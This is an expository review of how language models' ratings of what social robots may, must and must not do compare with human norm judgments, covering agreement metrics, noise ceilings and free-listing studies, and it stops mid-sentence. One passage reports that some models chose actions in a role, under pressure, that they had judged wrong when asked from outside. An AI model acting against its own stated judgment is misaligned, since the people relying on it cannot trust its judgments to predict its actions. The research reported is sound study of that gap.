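# How Well Language Models' Judgments of What Robots May, Must and Must Not Do Match Human Judgments

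## What is compared: norms, settings, and two sources of judgment

Social robots are robots that work among people, in places such as libraries, hospitals and private homes. Suppose a public library wants one for its reading room. The robot can greet each visitor, tell a loud visitor to be quiet, and pick up a book left open on a desk. Each of these actions may be unwelcome there, even though it sounds reasonable in the abstract. A spoken greeting may annoy people in a room where everyone else whispers. A visitor who would accept a reprimand from a librarian may resent one from a machine. The open book may belong to a reader who has gone to fetch another and wants to keep their place.

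The designer therefore needs to know what people in that library expect of one another and of a robot. The obvious way to find out is to ask them, but designers have begun to ask language models (the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT) instead. Researchers have begun to check the models' answers against people's.

### Norms and their strength

A norm is a community's shared expectation about what one should, may or should not do in a given setting. Much of the work that applies this idea to robots comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz and their co-authors. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not to perform an action in some context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and enough of them demand of each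 other that they follow it. The second condition separates norms from shared preferences. Standing in line to order coffee is a norm because people insist on it, whereas taking milk in the coffee is common but nobody demands it of others. Values such as fairness or dignity are broader than norms, because they apply to many acts in many settings and do not specify which act to perform in a particular one.

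Norm judgments come in three kinds: prescriptions (one must do the act), prohibitions (one must not), and permissions (one may). In most reading rooms, lowering one's voice is prescribed, shouting is prohibited, and using a laptop is permitted.

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, point out that a prescription directs a robot's action, while a prohibition only removes options. The number of possible prohibitions is unlimited, but none of them specifies what the robot should do next, so a library robot could obey them all by standing still all day.

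Permissions are easy to overlook, but Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, remark that the freedom to choose one's own books is as much a norm as a ban on blasphemous ones. The scheme of Malle and colleagues also separates permitted acts from acts that a setting's norms don't cover, giving the former a value of zero and the latter no value. A designer might care about this difference in the case of the open book, because visitors may agree that staff can clear desks, which is a permission, but may never have thought about whether a robot can.

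Norms also differ in deontic strength, which is how strongly something is required or forbidden. English has a graded vocabulary for this. On the side of prescriptions it runs from "suggested" to "required", and on the side of prohibitions from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". The 2020 paper, which uses the term deontic force, puts the whole range on one scale, from −1 for the strongest prohibition through 0 for a permission to +1 for the strongest prescription. It then writes a norm as five items:

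N = ⟨S, C, A, D<sub>f</sub>, P⟩

Here S is the community, C the context, A the action, D<sub>f</sub> the kind of norm and its strength, and P the prevalence, meaning how widely the community follows the norm. For the library, S might be the regular visitors, C the reading room during opening hours, A speaking in a low voice, D<sub>f</sub> an illustrative value near +0.8, and P the share of visitors who speak in a low voice. Strength and prevalence usually rise and fall together, but when a norm is dying out, people sometimes go on demanding that others follow it after many have stopped.

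Strength matters because norms can conflict. To tell a loud visitor to be quiet, the robot has to speak in a room where people expect silence. Malle and colleagues propose that a robot should compare the strengths of the norms involved and choose the action with the least serious violations. A strong prescription then overrides a moderate prohibition, as when a lie saves someone's life. They would also treat the robot's efficiency as a mild norm, perhaps +0.3, so that finishing the round of desks quickly can be weighed against being polite. To build such a robot, a designer needs people's judgments of how strongly an action is prescribed or prohibited, not just whether it is allowed.

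### Why the same act changes status

Laughing is appropriate at a party but not at a funeral. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, use this example to explain why assistants and social robots need more than a list of good and bad acts. People judge an act in its setting, meaning the place and occasion.

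Malle, Scheutz and their co-authors explain this by activation. People hold many norms in memory, and a setting brings the relevant ones to mind. Seeing a library, for instance, reminds them to be quiet. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) lists this context-sensitive activation as one of four properties of the human norm system, along with flexible learning, structured representation and continuous updating. In a method called free-listing, people write down every norm that comes to mind for a scene. Most of the prescriptions they name for one scene do not appear for another, while prohibitions carry over more often.

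The place is only one part of a setting. Malle and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, also list the time, the type of event, who is present and in what role, and the role of whoever performs the act. A reading room has different norms about laughter at ten in the morning than during an evening book launch. Roles can matter as much as the place. An observer who didn't understand the roles in a classroom would conclude that the teacher keeps breaking the norms that the students follow. Roles are also the hard part for the library robot. A librarian may tell a loud visitor to be quiet, but another visitor perhaps may not, so whether the robot may do so depends on which role people give it.

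Small changes in a setting can also seem to reverse a norm. Malle and colleagues describe a nursing robot that starts with the norm of being quiet in a patient's room. Later it has to learn that it should answer the patient's questions and announce itself when delivering medication. They treat these as norms for variants of the setting, so the robot can keep the original norm. This makes research difficult because a short written description leaves out most such details. "Reading in church" could mean reading a novel in the back pew or a psalm with the congregation, and whoever rates the phrase has to choose one interpretation.

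The last variable is the community, which may be small. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *LUDIUS*, a benchmark for household robots, that norms can arise at the level of a country, a community or a single family. A designer with good data on one country's libraries may still know little about what a particular branch expects.

### Why text might carry norms, and why it might not

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers then train it further, with examples and ratings of good answers, so that it follows instructions. The model replies to a user's typed request, called a prompt, by producing text piece by piece, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield different replies. A vision-language model also takes images or video frames. Neither kind has first-hand experience of a library,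 so whatever its replies reflect about behavior there has to come from the training material, the developers' later training or the prompt.

There are good reasons to expect training text to help. People write a great deal about conduct, in posted rules, staff handbooks, etiquette columns, and complaints about phone calls in libraries. Malle and colleagues sort the evidence from which people learn norms into explicit instructions, patterns of behavior, the consequences of behavior, and approval or disapproval, and writing preserves some of each. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* that language is a rich store of cultural knowledge, from which a system could learn norms by statistical learning alone. This conflicts with strong versions of the theory of embodied cognition, which hold that understanding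 a social situation requires having been in one. Moderate versions are compatible with it because they accept that people can pass on experience by describing it.

The main reason for doubt is that people seldom write down what everyone already knows, which linguists call reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) notes that writers presuppose many commonsense facts and discuss unusual events at length. Norms seem especially prone to this bias. Malle and colleagues observe that signs stating norms are rare, that spoken instructions may be rarer still, and that nobody gets praised for standing in line. People do comment when someone cuts in line, so one would expect the written record to mention breaches more often than compliance.

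It is unclear how damaging this is. A complaint about a breach implies the norm that someone broke, so a model could learn a good deal about the norms for phone calls in reading rooms from people's complaints. A model is most likely to miss norms that hardly anyone breaks, such as not standing silently behind a reader's chair, which a robot might well do. Scale may also help. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical color of objects, which people also tend to leave unstated, and concluded that very large models can overcome certain types of reporting bias. But colors are much simpler than manners, so the result is at best encouraging.

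Text may also cover some norms in more detail than others, or be misleading. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people discuss cultural differences over vulgar conduct more explicitly than other cultural differences. Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films may give too much attention to kissing at the cinema and too little to the people sitting nearby.

Wynn and colleagues raise a more radical objection, that norms shift too quickly and vary too much between groups for knowledge from training to keep up. Many norms are arbitrary, like dress codes and greeting rituals, so nobody could work them out from first principles. Groups often enforce them by silence, avoidance or exclusion, without stating which rule someone broke. If the regulars at one library always leave the window seat to an elderly reader, that custom may not be written down anywhere. The objection seems strong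 for small groups and much weaker for norms that a whole country has shared for decades, which are the ones most surveys ask about.

It also matters whether the actor is a person or a robot. Few libraries have had a robot, so most of what people have written about conduct in reading rooms concerns human visitors and staff. A model could reproduce the norms for people quite well and still have little information about the norms for a robot.

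### Four things to ask a model for

Across studies that compare models with people, the questions put to the model fall into four kinds, which the library robot can illustrate.

| What the researcher asks for | Example | What the researcher usually compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| A list of norms | "Write down everything a robot should do in a reading room." | Lists that people wrote |
| The model's own rating | "How appropriate is it for a robot to tell a loud visitor to be quiet, from 0 to 9?" | Ratings that people gave |
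| A prediction of the average human rating | "What average rating would library visitors give to this act?" | The average of people's ratings |
| A choice of action | "You control the robot. A visitor is talking loudly. What do you do?" | An action that the researchers, or a panel of people, consider right |

A list of norms shows which ones come up without a hint, but not whether the model or person who produced it would have rejected a missing norm or just did not mention it. A rating avoids this problem because the researcher names the act, but even a top score does not distinguish a prescription from a permission. For example, a top score for greeting visitors would show that people welcome the greeting, but not whether they would mind if the robot said nothing.

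Ratings and predictions are easy to confuse because both are numbers on the same scale. A person's rating expresses their own view, but a model belongs to no community, so its rating is hard to interpret when the prompt doesn't specify whose view counts. A prompt that asks for a prediction does specify this. Strimling and colleagues asked models to estimate the average rating that respondents in the United States would give, whereas each respondent had given their own rating. They defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness mostly report a shared standard and only partly a personal taste, which is plausible for behavior such as laughing at a funeral. They also accept that the tasks differ and suggest that later studies could ask people to predict the average too.

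Even for people, the two questions can have different answers. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) asks models how much agreement they anticipate with rules of thumb about conduct. It draws on earlier work finding that individuals often overestimate how widely others share their opinions. For example, a library visitor who dislikes robots may assume that everybody does.

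Choosing an action differs most from the other kinds of judgment. In *LUDIUS*, a vision-language model controls a simulated household robot, receives the house rules, and issues commands such as moving, speaking or handing something over. In one episode, a resident tells the robot that a blue cup contains wine, and a young child who thinks it is juice asks for some. A model could easily judge that the child must not have the wine, but refusing is not enough to pass. The cup is still within the child's reach, so the robot has to move it away.

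A model may know which act is right and still choose another, which is a separate problem. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gave five openly available models the same situations in two separate calls. In one call, for example, the model reads about Dana, a hospital administrator whose job depends on reporting a shorter average emergency-room wait than the true one, and picks the option it judges right for her. In the other, the model takes Dana's role and picks what to do. Two of the five models sometimes chose an act in the role that they had judged wrong from outside, and did so more often under pressure. The method detected no such gap in the other three. All the situations involve a human actor and a fixed set of options, so they are only indirect evidence about robots. They do show that a model's good score on judgments does not guarantee that it will act on those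 judgments.

Conversely, a robot may follow the house rules in its prompt without any general grasp of what people expect. Kim and colleagues reversed some of the rules they supplied, for example so that the robot should serve children before elders at a family holiday, to check that the episodes measure whether a model follows the norms it receives. Success on such a task is useful to a designer who already knows the norms of the library and can write them down, but of little use to one who hoped to learn them from the model.

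## How agreement is scored, and against which people

Suppose the designer has a model rate four acts by the library robot from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and asks a group of visitors to do the same. The designer then has to choose a measure of agreement, and a model can look excellent on one measure and poor on another. The designer also has to decide whether those visitors are the right people to compare the model with.

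### Correlation, distance and matching labels

Let h<sub>i</sub> be people's average rating of act i, m<sub>i</sub> the model's rating of it, and n the number of acts. A bar over a letter means the average over all acts. The Pearson correlation shows how closely the two sets of ratings follow a straight line, from −1 to 1:

r = Σ(m<sub>i</sub> − m̄)(h<sub>i</sub> − h̄) / √[Σ(m<sub>i</sub> − m̄)² × Σ(h<sub>i</sub> − h̄)²]

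Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is Pearson's r computed on the acts' ranks (1 for the highest rating, 2 for the next), so it depends only on their order. Explained variance, R², is usually r squared, which is the share of the variation in people's ratings that a straight-line function of the model's ratings accounts for.

Two other measures depend on how far apart the ratings are:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |m<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>i</sub>|

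signed offset = (1/n) Σ (m<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>i</sub>)

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the model's errors in scale points. The signed offset keeps the plus and minus signs, so errors in opposite directions cancel out, leaving the model's general tendency to rate too high or too low.

Many studies use labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable" instead of numbers. The simplest measure is then exact-match accuracy, the share of acts to which the model and the people give the same label. It can be misleading when one label is much more common. If people accept 90 of 100 acts, a program that answers "acceptable" every time has an accuracy of 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

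κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed accuracy and p<sub>e</sub> is the accuracy expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. For the program that always answers "acceptable", both are 0.9, so kappa is 0.

The invented ratings below show how these measures can give conflicting results. An act counts as acceptable if its rating is above the scale's midpoint of 4.5.

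| Act by the robot | Visitors' average | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide a visitor to a shelf on request | 7 | 8 | 7 | 5.75 |
| Tell a loud visitor to be quiet | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4.75 |
| Greet every visitor aloud | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.25 |
| Clear away a book left open | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.25 |
| **Rank correlation** | | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| **Explained variance (r²)** | | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| **MAE** | | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
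| **Signed offset** | | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Exact-match accuracy** | | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| **Kappa** | | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Model A rates every act one point too high. The order and spacing of its ratings are right, so its correlation is perfect, but its MAE is 1. A robot that performed every act the model rated above the midpoint would greet every visitor aloud, which visitors on average don't want. Subtracting one point from each rating would fix this, but the designer would have to ask people to find out how much to subtract.

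Model B has the lowest MAE of the three but reverses the two middle acts. A robot following its ratings would greet everyone and leave loud visitors alone, when visitors prefer the opposite in both cases. Subtracting a constant would not help. Model C puts the acts in the right order but spreads its ratings over only half the range. Its MAE is larger than Model B's, yet all its labels match. Eriksson and colleagues measure compression as the ratio of the model's spread to the survey's, which is 0.5 for Model C. They calculate it across societies for a single act, so a value below 1 means the model makes societies look too similar.

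Real models can also do better on one measure and worse on another. When Strimling and colleagues asked models to predict Americans' average ratings of everyday behavior by people, GPT-5 explained more of the variance than the older GPT-4.5 (0.91 against 0.89) but had a larger MAE (0.81 points against 0.68). Correlation is more useful to a designer who wants to know which of two acts people mind less, while MAE is more useful to one who compares ratings with a fixed threshold. Explained variance also has a second definition, 1 − Σ(h<sub>i</sub> − m<sub>i</sub>)² / Σ(h<sub>i</sub> − h̄)², which depends on the distances between the model's ratings and people's. By that formula, Model A's score falls from 1 to 0.69, so R² values from two papers may not measure the same thing.

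Exact-match accuracy ignores the order of labels. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* uses five answers, from "fewer than 1% of people would agree" to "more than 90%". If most people choose the second answer, exact-match accuracy treats the first and the fifth as equally wrong. The study therefore numbers the answers from 0 to 4 and measures the distance between the model's answer and the most common human one, which amounts to an MAE for ordered labels. It also reports Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works for any number of raters and can take the order of answers into account. An alpha of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

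### The highest score a model could reach

The visitors' average of 4 for the greeting is uncertain, because five other visitors might have averaged 4.6. A model that predicted 4.6 would then have had no error. Because the human data are noisy, even a perfect predictor would fall short of a correlation of 1. The highest correlation it could reach is called the noise ceiling.

To derive it, suppose that each act has a true average, the one that the whole community would give, and that these true averages have a standard deviation of σ across acts. Each visitor's rating differs from the true average by a random amount with standard deviation s. The reliability of a single rating is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between acts:

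q<sub>1</sub> = σ² / (σ² + s²)

Averaging over k raters divides the random part of the variance by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

q<sub>k</sub> = σ² / (σ² + s²/k) = k q<sub>1</sub> / (1 + (k − 1) q<sub>1</sub>)

The right-hand side is the Spearman–Brown formula. A perfect predictor would give the true averages, and their correlation with the observed averages is σ² / (σ √(σ² + s²/k)), which simplifies to √q<sub>k</sub>, the noise ceiling for r. The ceiling for explained variance is its square, q<sub>k</sub>.

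With a spread between raters of s = 2 points, the ceiling for r depends on the number of raters and on how much the acts differ:

| Raters per act | Very different acts (σ = 2) | Similar acts (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Real ratings can be noisier than the middle column suggests. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look in photographs, puts the reliability of a single rating at just under 0.14. This gives a ceiling of 0.37 with one rating per photograph, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. In *VIPBench* (2026), where listeners judged whether two recordings had the same speaker, reliability was low for one type of pair despite about 37 judgments each, because the listeners' answers hardly differed from pair to pair. The same could happen in a study of norms that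 included only mildly awkward acts, which would make a model's low correlation hard to interpret.

Researchers rarely know σ and s in advance, so they often split the raters at random into two halves, correlate the halves' averages, and apply the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 to estimate the reliability of the whole group. *VIPBench* averages the result over 100 random splits and gets 0.705, which it correctly treats as the ceiling for explained variance. The ceiling for r would be the square root, 0.84. *SCRIBE* (2026), a paper on representing the meaning of language, reports the square root instead, so "noise ceiling" can mean either quantity, depending on the paper.

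The model's answers contain noise too, since the same prompt can yield different numbers. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) combines the human and model reliabilities by taking the square root of their product. Eriksson and colleagues divide their correlations by this quantity to estimate what they would be without noise. Averaged over scenarios, their models' correlations with differences between societies ranged from 0.23 to 0.33 before the correction and from 0.26 to 0.40 after it. Noise therefore explains only a small part of the models' weakness on that task.

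For labels, researchers can estimate the ceiling by predicting each person's label from the other people's labels. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), ten people chose between the same pairs of sentences. Predicting each person's choice from the majority vote of the other nine gave a lower bound on the ceiling, and predicting it from the majority vote of all ten gave an upper bound.

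Because human averages are estimated from samples, even a perfect model would have a nonzero MAE. In the data of Strimling and colleagues, the median standard error of the human average is 0.32 points. For an act with that standard error, a model that predicted the true population average would still differ from the sample average by about 0.26 points on average.

These calculations treat disagreement between raters as random error. That is reasonable when people hesitate between a 6 and a 7, but not when the library's students welcome the robot and its older regulars resent it. Measures that compare the whole distribution of answers suit contested cases better. A high ceiling also doesn't show that the raters were the right people to ask, because a thousand people who have never visited the library could produce a very reliable average.

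### Comparing a model with individual people

An MAE of 0.7 means little to most readers, so some studies compare the model's error with each participant's. They calculate each participant's average distance from the group's mean in the same way as the model's, then count the participants whose distance is larger. Strimling and colleagues call this individual-level benchmarking. In their data, GPT-4.5 had a smaller error than all 555 participants, and each of the other models had a smaller error than at least 98% of them.

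The result is less surprising than it sounds, because individual ratings vary widely. If ratings of an act follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, a typical rater's distance from the mean is s√(2/π), or about 0.8s. Each scenario in that study had about 40 ratings, so a standard error of 0.32 implies that s is about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. A typical participant should therefore be about 1.6 points from the mean, while the models' errors were between 0.68 and 0.87. Each participant rated 50 scenarios, so ratings that happen to fall near the mean and ratings that happen to fall far from it mostly balance out. Nearly every participant's average error is therefore fairly close to 1.6, and a predictor with an average error below 1 point beats almost all of them.

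Such a predictor need not understand the norms better than the people it beats. A visitor who dislikes being greeted and rates the greeting 1 may know that most others would give it a 4. The study counts the distance from the mean as error, even though it asked for the visitor's own view. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), a follow-up with the same 555 scenarios, made the comparison fairer by also asking 320 people to estimate the average rating. The models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme ratings even when asked to estimate a population average, so the difference between the tasks can't fully explain the models' advantage.

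A designer, however, would ask more than one visitor, and the average of k people has a typical error of only 0.8s/√k because their individual errors partly cancel out. Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, used this effect to define the "number needed to beat" as the number of people a researcher must average to match the model. He collected new ratings of English words, such as how concrete or positive they are, and averaged them over random groups of one person, two people, and so on. He then compared how well each group's average and GPT-4's ratings correlated with previously published ratings. GPT-4 did better than a single person on all four sets of ratings, but on some of them the average of two people matched it.

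The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for norms. The average of k new raters would differ from the 40-person average by about 0.8s√(1/k + 1/40). With s = 2, that equals GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 when k is six or seven, and the 0.87 of Claude Sonnet 4, the least accurate model, when k is about four. This assumes that people disagree equally about every scenario, which they surely don't. GPT-4.5 can be described as "more accurate than all 555 participants" or "about as accurate as a panel of six or seven", and the second description is more useful to someone deciding whether to run a survey. The follow-up also found that different models, and different runs of one model, make similar errors, so averaging their estimates improves accuracy very little, whereas averaging people's estimates improves it a great deal.

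The comparison also depends on which individual serves as the benchmark. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses 140 spoken responses, all rated by the same 80 trained raters. The average of all 80 was almost free of noise, with a ceiling of 0.99. On the study's main measure, individual raters' correlations with that average had a mean of 0.62 and a median of 0.73. A program that scored 0.70 would therefore beat the mean but not the median, and would still be far below the ceiling. Participants can also have a small unfair advantage when a study scores them against an average that includes their own rating. Eriksson and colleagues remove this advantage by comparing each respondent with the mean of the others.

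### Which question people answered

So far the human average has served as the correct answer, but that average depends on what the researchers asked. In most surveys, people give their own evaluation of an act. This is simple, and people know best what they themselves think. It also suits a designer who mainly wants to avoid annoying anyone. But the answers mix the shared norm with personal taste.

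Asking what others would approve of is closer to the definition of a norm as something people expect of each other, and it may better predict what visitors will say aloud to a robot. But everyone in a group can misjudge what the others approve of. Suppose visitors privately give the robot's greeting a 6 on average, while each believes the others would give it a 4. A model that predicts 4 is then correctly scored as off by 2 points against visitors' own ratings and by 0 against their beliefs about others' ratings.

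A researcher could also record what people do. Observation does not depend on anyone's honesty or memory, and it would reveal customs that nobody thinks to mention. But common behavior is not always approved, as with phone calls in a library reading room. With robots, there is also almost nothing to observe yet.

Some labels combine approval and frequency. For *NORMBANK*, a collection of 155,000 judgments about human behavior in particular situations, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) gave annotators a behavior and a setting and asked them to specify when the behavior would be "expected", "okay" or "unexpected". A behavior is expected if duty requires it or if it is very likely, and unexpected if it is forbidden or very unlikely. Approval and frequency usually go together for human behavior, but they might not for robots. A robot returning books to the shelves would be an unlikely sight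 in most libraries, yet few people would object to it. A model that labeled the act "okay" could be marked wrong just because the act is rare.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that annotators label the same thing differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether it breaks a rule. In the library, people might answer yes to "Is this visitor speaking above a whisper?" but no to "Is this visitor breaking the rule about quiet?" The study also found that training models on the factual labels introduces a notable error if the models are meant to judge violations. A robot that reprimands visitors is judging violations, so it needs to be scored against people's answers to the second question.

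Researchers also have to combine the answers. A majority label is clear and easy to score, but it gives the same result for an act that 55% of people accept as for one that 95% accept. Averages keep that difference but can produce a number that nobody chose. If 60% of visitors give the greeting a 9 and the rest give it a 0, the most common answer is 9 and the average is 5.4, so a model that answers 9 is exactly right by the first measure and 3.6 points too high by the second.

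### Which people answered it

Trained annotators can consistently apply a scheme that might be too complicated for ordinary visitors. The annotators for *NORMBANK* had to pass a six-question test and then received detailed written feedback on trial tasks before they could start. Even so, when outside evaluators checked a sample of the final labels, a majority of them judged only about half fully correct. Ziems and colleagues attribute such disagreements to differences in what people know and believe. For instance, one annotator labeled it normal for Cambodians to honor their ancestors at Cambodian New Year, while another, who didn't know the custom, labeled it unexpected. A model that disagrees with a label may therefore be right about the norm.

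The people who use or work in a library have the strongest claim to be the reference for a library robot, because the norms are theirs. Staff know what visitors complain about, and visitors also know what they put up with without complaining. But the two groups may disagree, and a small branch might provide only a handful of raters, which lowers the ceiling on agreement. A general online sample is cheap and can supply 40 ratings per act, but it is a sensible choice only for norms that a whole country shares.

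A model's score depends on whose judgments it is compared with. In *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 612 volunteers from many countries rated how acceptable 300 acts by people are. Groups sometimes clearly disagreed. For example, women rated "telling a woman what to do" −1.33 on average, which counts as bad, while men rated it −0.38, which counts as okay. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.74 with the average ratings of people from English-speaking countries and from the countries the study calls Confucian, but at only 0.47 with those of the African-Islamic and Latin American groups. Santy and colleagues conclude that models and datasets align best with Western, White, college-educated and younger people.

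The noise ceiling makes some of these gaps hard to interpret. The English-speaking group supplied 8,289 ratings, or about 28 per act, while the African-Islamic group supplied 316, or about one per act. Agreement within the groups also differed, with alphas of 0.51 and 0.20 respectively. Treating alpha as the reliability of a single rating gives a ceiling of about 0.98 for the English-speaking group and 0.46 for the African-Islamic group. By that estimate, GPT-4's score of 0.47 for the African-Islamic group is about as high as any predictor could reach. The same calculation almost closes the gap between White volunteers (0.70) and Black volunteers (0.57), who had similar levels of internal agreement but supplied very different numbers of ratings. These estimates are crude because alpha is uncertain with so few ratings, and some acts probably received more ratings than others. The lower scores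 are therefore only weak evidence that GPT-4 matches some groups' norms less well, though they don't rule it out.

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* has a similar problem. It compares 11 models with groups drawn from 100 annotators in the United States, who estimated how many people would agree with 400 rules of thumb about human conduct. Nine of the models came closest to annotators aged 18 to 29. Eight came closest to those with incomes between $75,000 and $100,000, but the other three came closest to the lowest income group. The study concludes that models reflect younger and wealthier people. Across all the annotators, alpha was −0.03, so they agreed no more than chance. Each group's most common answer is therefore unstable, and which group comes out closest may depend a good deal on chance.

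Differences between countries are more reliable when the samples are larger. Eriksson and colleagues, whose survey had a median of 54 ratings per scenario in each society, found somewhat smaller errors for more developed societies, even after removing each society's offset. But most of that trend disappeared once they accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. UMass Amherst (2026) reports that GPT-4o estimated the overall moral concerns of people in Western nations more accurately than those of people elsewhere.

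Within a country, the choice of people sometimes makes no difference to a model's score. Eriksson and colleagues recalculated the averages for 54 societies from university students alone. These correlated at 0.98 with the full samples' averages, and GPT-5's correlation with the differences between societies was 0.28 whichever averages were used. But students made up about 70% of the respondents on average, so both sets of averages came largely from the same people. Comparing a library's own visitors with an online sample would be a stricter test. The studies described here recruited their raters online or surveyed mostly students, and they tested models on norms using only acts performed by people, so they don't show how much the choice of raters would matter for a robot.

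## Lists of norms written by people and by models

All the measures described so far require a researcher to choose the acts in advance. If the designer asks about only four acts by the library robot, the answers won't reveal a norm that the designer never thought of. Free-listing avoids this because people supply the norms themselves. A model can also write such a list in seconds, but checking whether the list is good takes more work.

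### How researchers collect and count the lists

Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) describe the method in detail in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*. They recruited 121 people online and analyzed the answers of 119. Each person saw photographs of four everyday public scenes from a set of eight that included a library, a restaurant, a beach and a boardroom. Before each photograph, participants read which role to imagine having, such as waiter or customer. Below the photograph was a question, which was the same for all four scenes but differed between groups: "What are you supposed to do here?", "What are you allowed to do here?" or "What are you not allowed to do here?" Participants typed as many answers as they could in 60 seconds.

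People word the same norm in different ways, so two coders gave a common label to answers with nearly the same meaning, such as "be quiet", "be silent" and "don't talk". They did not merge answers that might refer to different norms, such as "serve customers" and "deliver food". The researchers then ranked the norms by the share of participants who had named each one, a measure they call agreement or consensus.

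Malle and colleagues (2020) propose using such lists as a robot's "Starting Norm Base", which people would correct by giving feedback on actions the robot proposes. For a nursing robot, the researchers would also consult hospital manuals and interview the people involved. But the experiments' question was about "you", a person in a human role, so the lists contain norms for people, not robots.

### What people listed

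Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, report what people wrote when asked what one is allowed to do in the library. Of the participants, 84% listed reading, 68% studying, 47% sitting, 47% checking out books, and 32% each using computers, learning and being quiet. These shares are rough because the study divided 100 participants among three questions and two sets of scenes. Each list therefore comes from about 17 people, and 32% of them is five or six. The 2017, 2020 and 2021 papers also use the same eight scenes and probably share some data, so they shouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

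The 2021 paper gives results for all three kinds of norm. Its last two figures come from a second experiment, in which other participants saw the same scenes and answered yes or no about 14 acts in each. People had often listed seven of the acts for that scene, and the other seven came from the lists for other scenes.

| | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms listed per person and scene | 6.4 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
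| Average consensus on the ten most common norms | 37% | 38% | 27% |
| Top-ten norms that appeared for only one scene | 87.5% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| "Yes" to a scene's own norms | 95% | 98% | 83% |
| "Yes" to norms from other scenes | 51% | 65% | 68% |

People agree much more when they are asked whether a norm holds than when they have to think of norms themselves. Sarathy and colleagues found that only about a third of participants listed learning as something one may do in a library, but 99% of the answers about the seven acts listed for the library were "yes". A norm's absence from people's lists is therefore weak evidence that they would reject it. A "yes" is also fairly weak evidence that a norm belongs to a scene, because people accepted about half of the prescriptions that the researchers had borrowed from other scenes.

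The difference between prescriptions and prohibitions is harder to explain. One possibility was that "not allowed" takes longer to process because it is a negation, but Malle and colleagues found the same pattern in a replication that used "forbidden" instead. Their explanation is that a scene directly brings to mind what one should do there, while people recall a prohibition only when they consider the act. A beach may need a rule against nudity, since some beaches permit it, but it doesn't need one against murder. Reaction times partly support this explanation. People confirmed a scene's own prescriptions faster than borrowed ones (about 1.1 seconds against 1.3), but they were slower with a scene's own prohibitions than with borrowed ones (about 1.5 against 1.4). The researchers have no ready explanation for this reversal. They also caution that their eight ordinary scenes may not be typical,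 and that dangerous places might bring more prohibitions to mind.

If this explanation is right, free-listing will probably work worst for the prohibitions a robot needs most. Visitors, like the writers of training text, are unlikely to mention acts that hardly anyone has seen, such as a robot stopping silently behind a reader's chair.

To check whether people asked for norms simply write down whatever a photograph reminds them of, the replication included a group who were not told about norms and wrote what came to mind for each scene. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions matched one of that group's ten most common answers. A similar control would be useful for language models, which might easily list things associated with libraries when asked what to do in one.

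### Scoring a model's list against people's

Comparing lists starts with matching paraphrases, a step that requires much of the judgment. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compared examples of categories listed by 365 Italian speakers with models' examples by exact wording, and acknowledges that this can count good answers as mismatches. The problem is worse for norms because they are longer than single nouns. For example, "keep your voice down" and "whisper" share no words. Coders can match by meaning instead, but then they have to decide how similar two answers must be to count as a match. Sarathy and colleagues counted "listening" and "listening to music" as different answers, a strict rule that lowers any overlap score.

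A loose rule for matching norms favors vague answers. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (2026) scored models' written advice on social dilemmas from Denmark against solutions that people had agreed with. Smaller models did better than larger ones, apparently because their recommendations were shorter and more general. The larger models' advice often had a similar aim to people's solutions but included details that differed from theirs. Similarly, a model that wrote "be considerate" could match many of a library's norms without telling a robot what to do. Coders should also decide in advance whether "must" and "should" count as the same norm, since models may say "must" more readily than people do.

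After matching, let H be the set of common human norms, for example all those that at least 20% of people named, and M the set of norms in the model's list. Let w<sub>h</sub> be the share of people who named norm h. Three measures are then useful:

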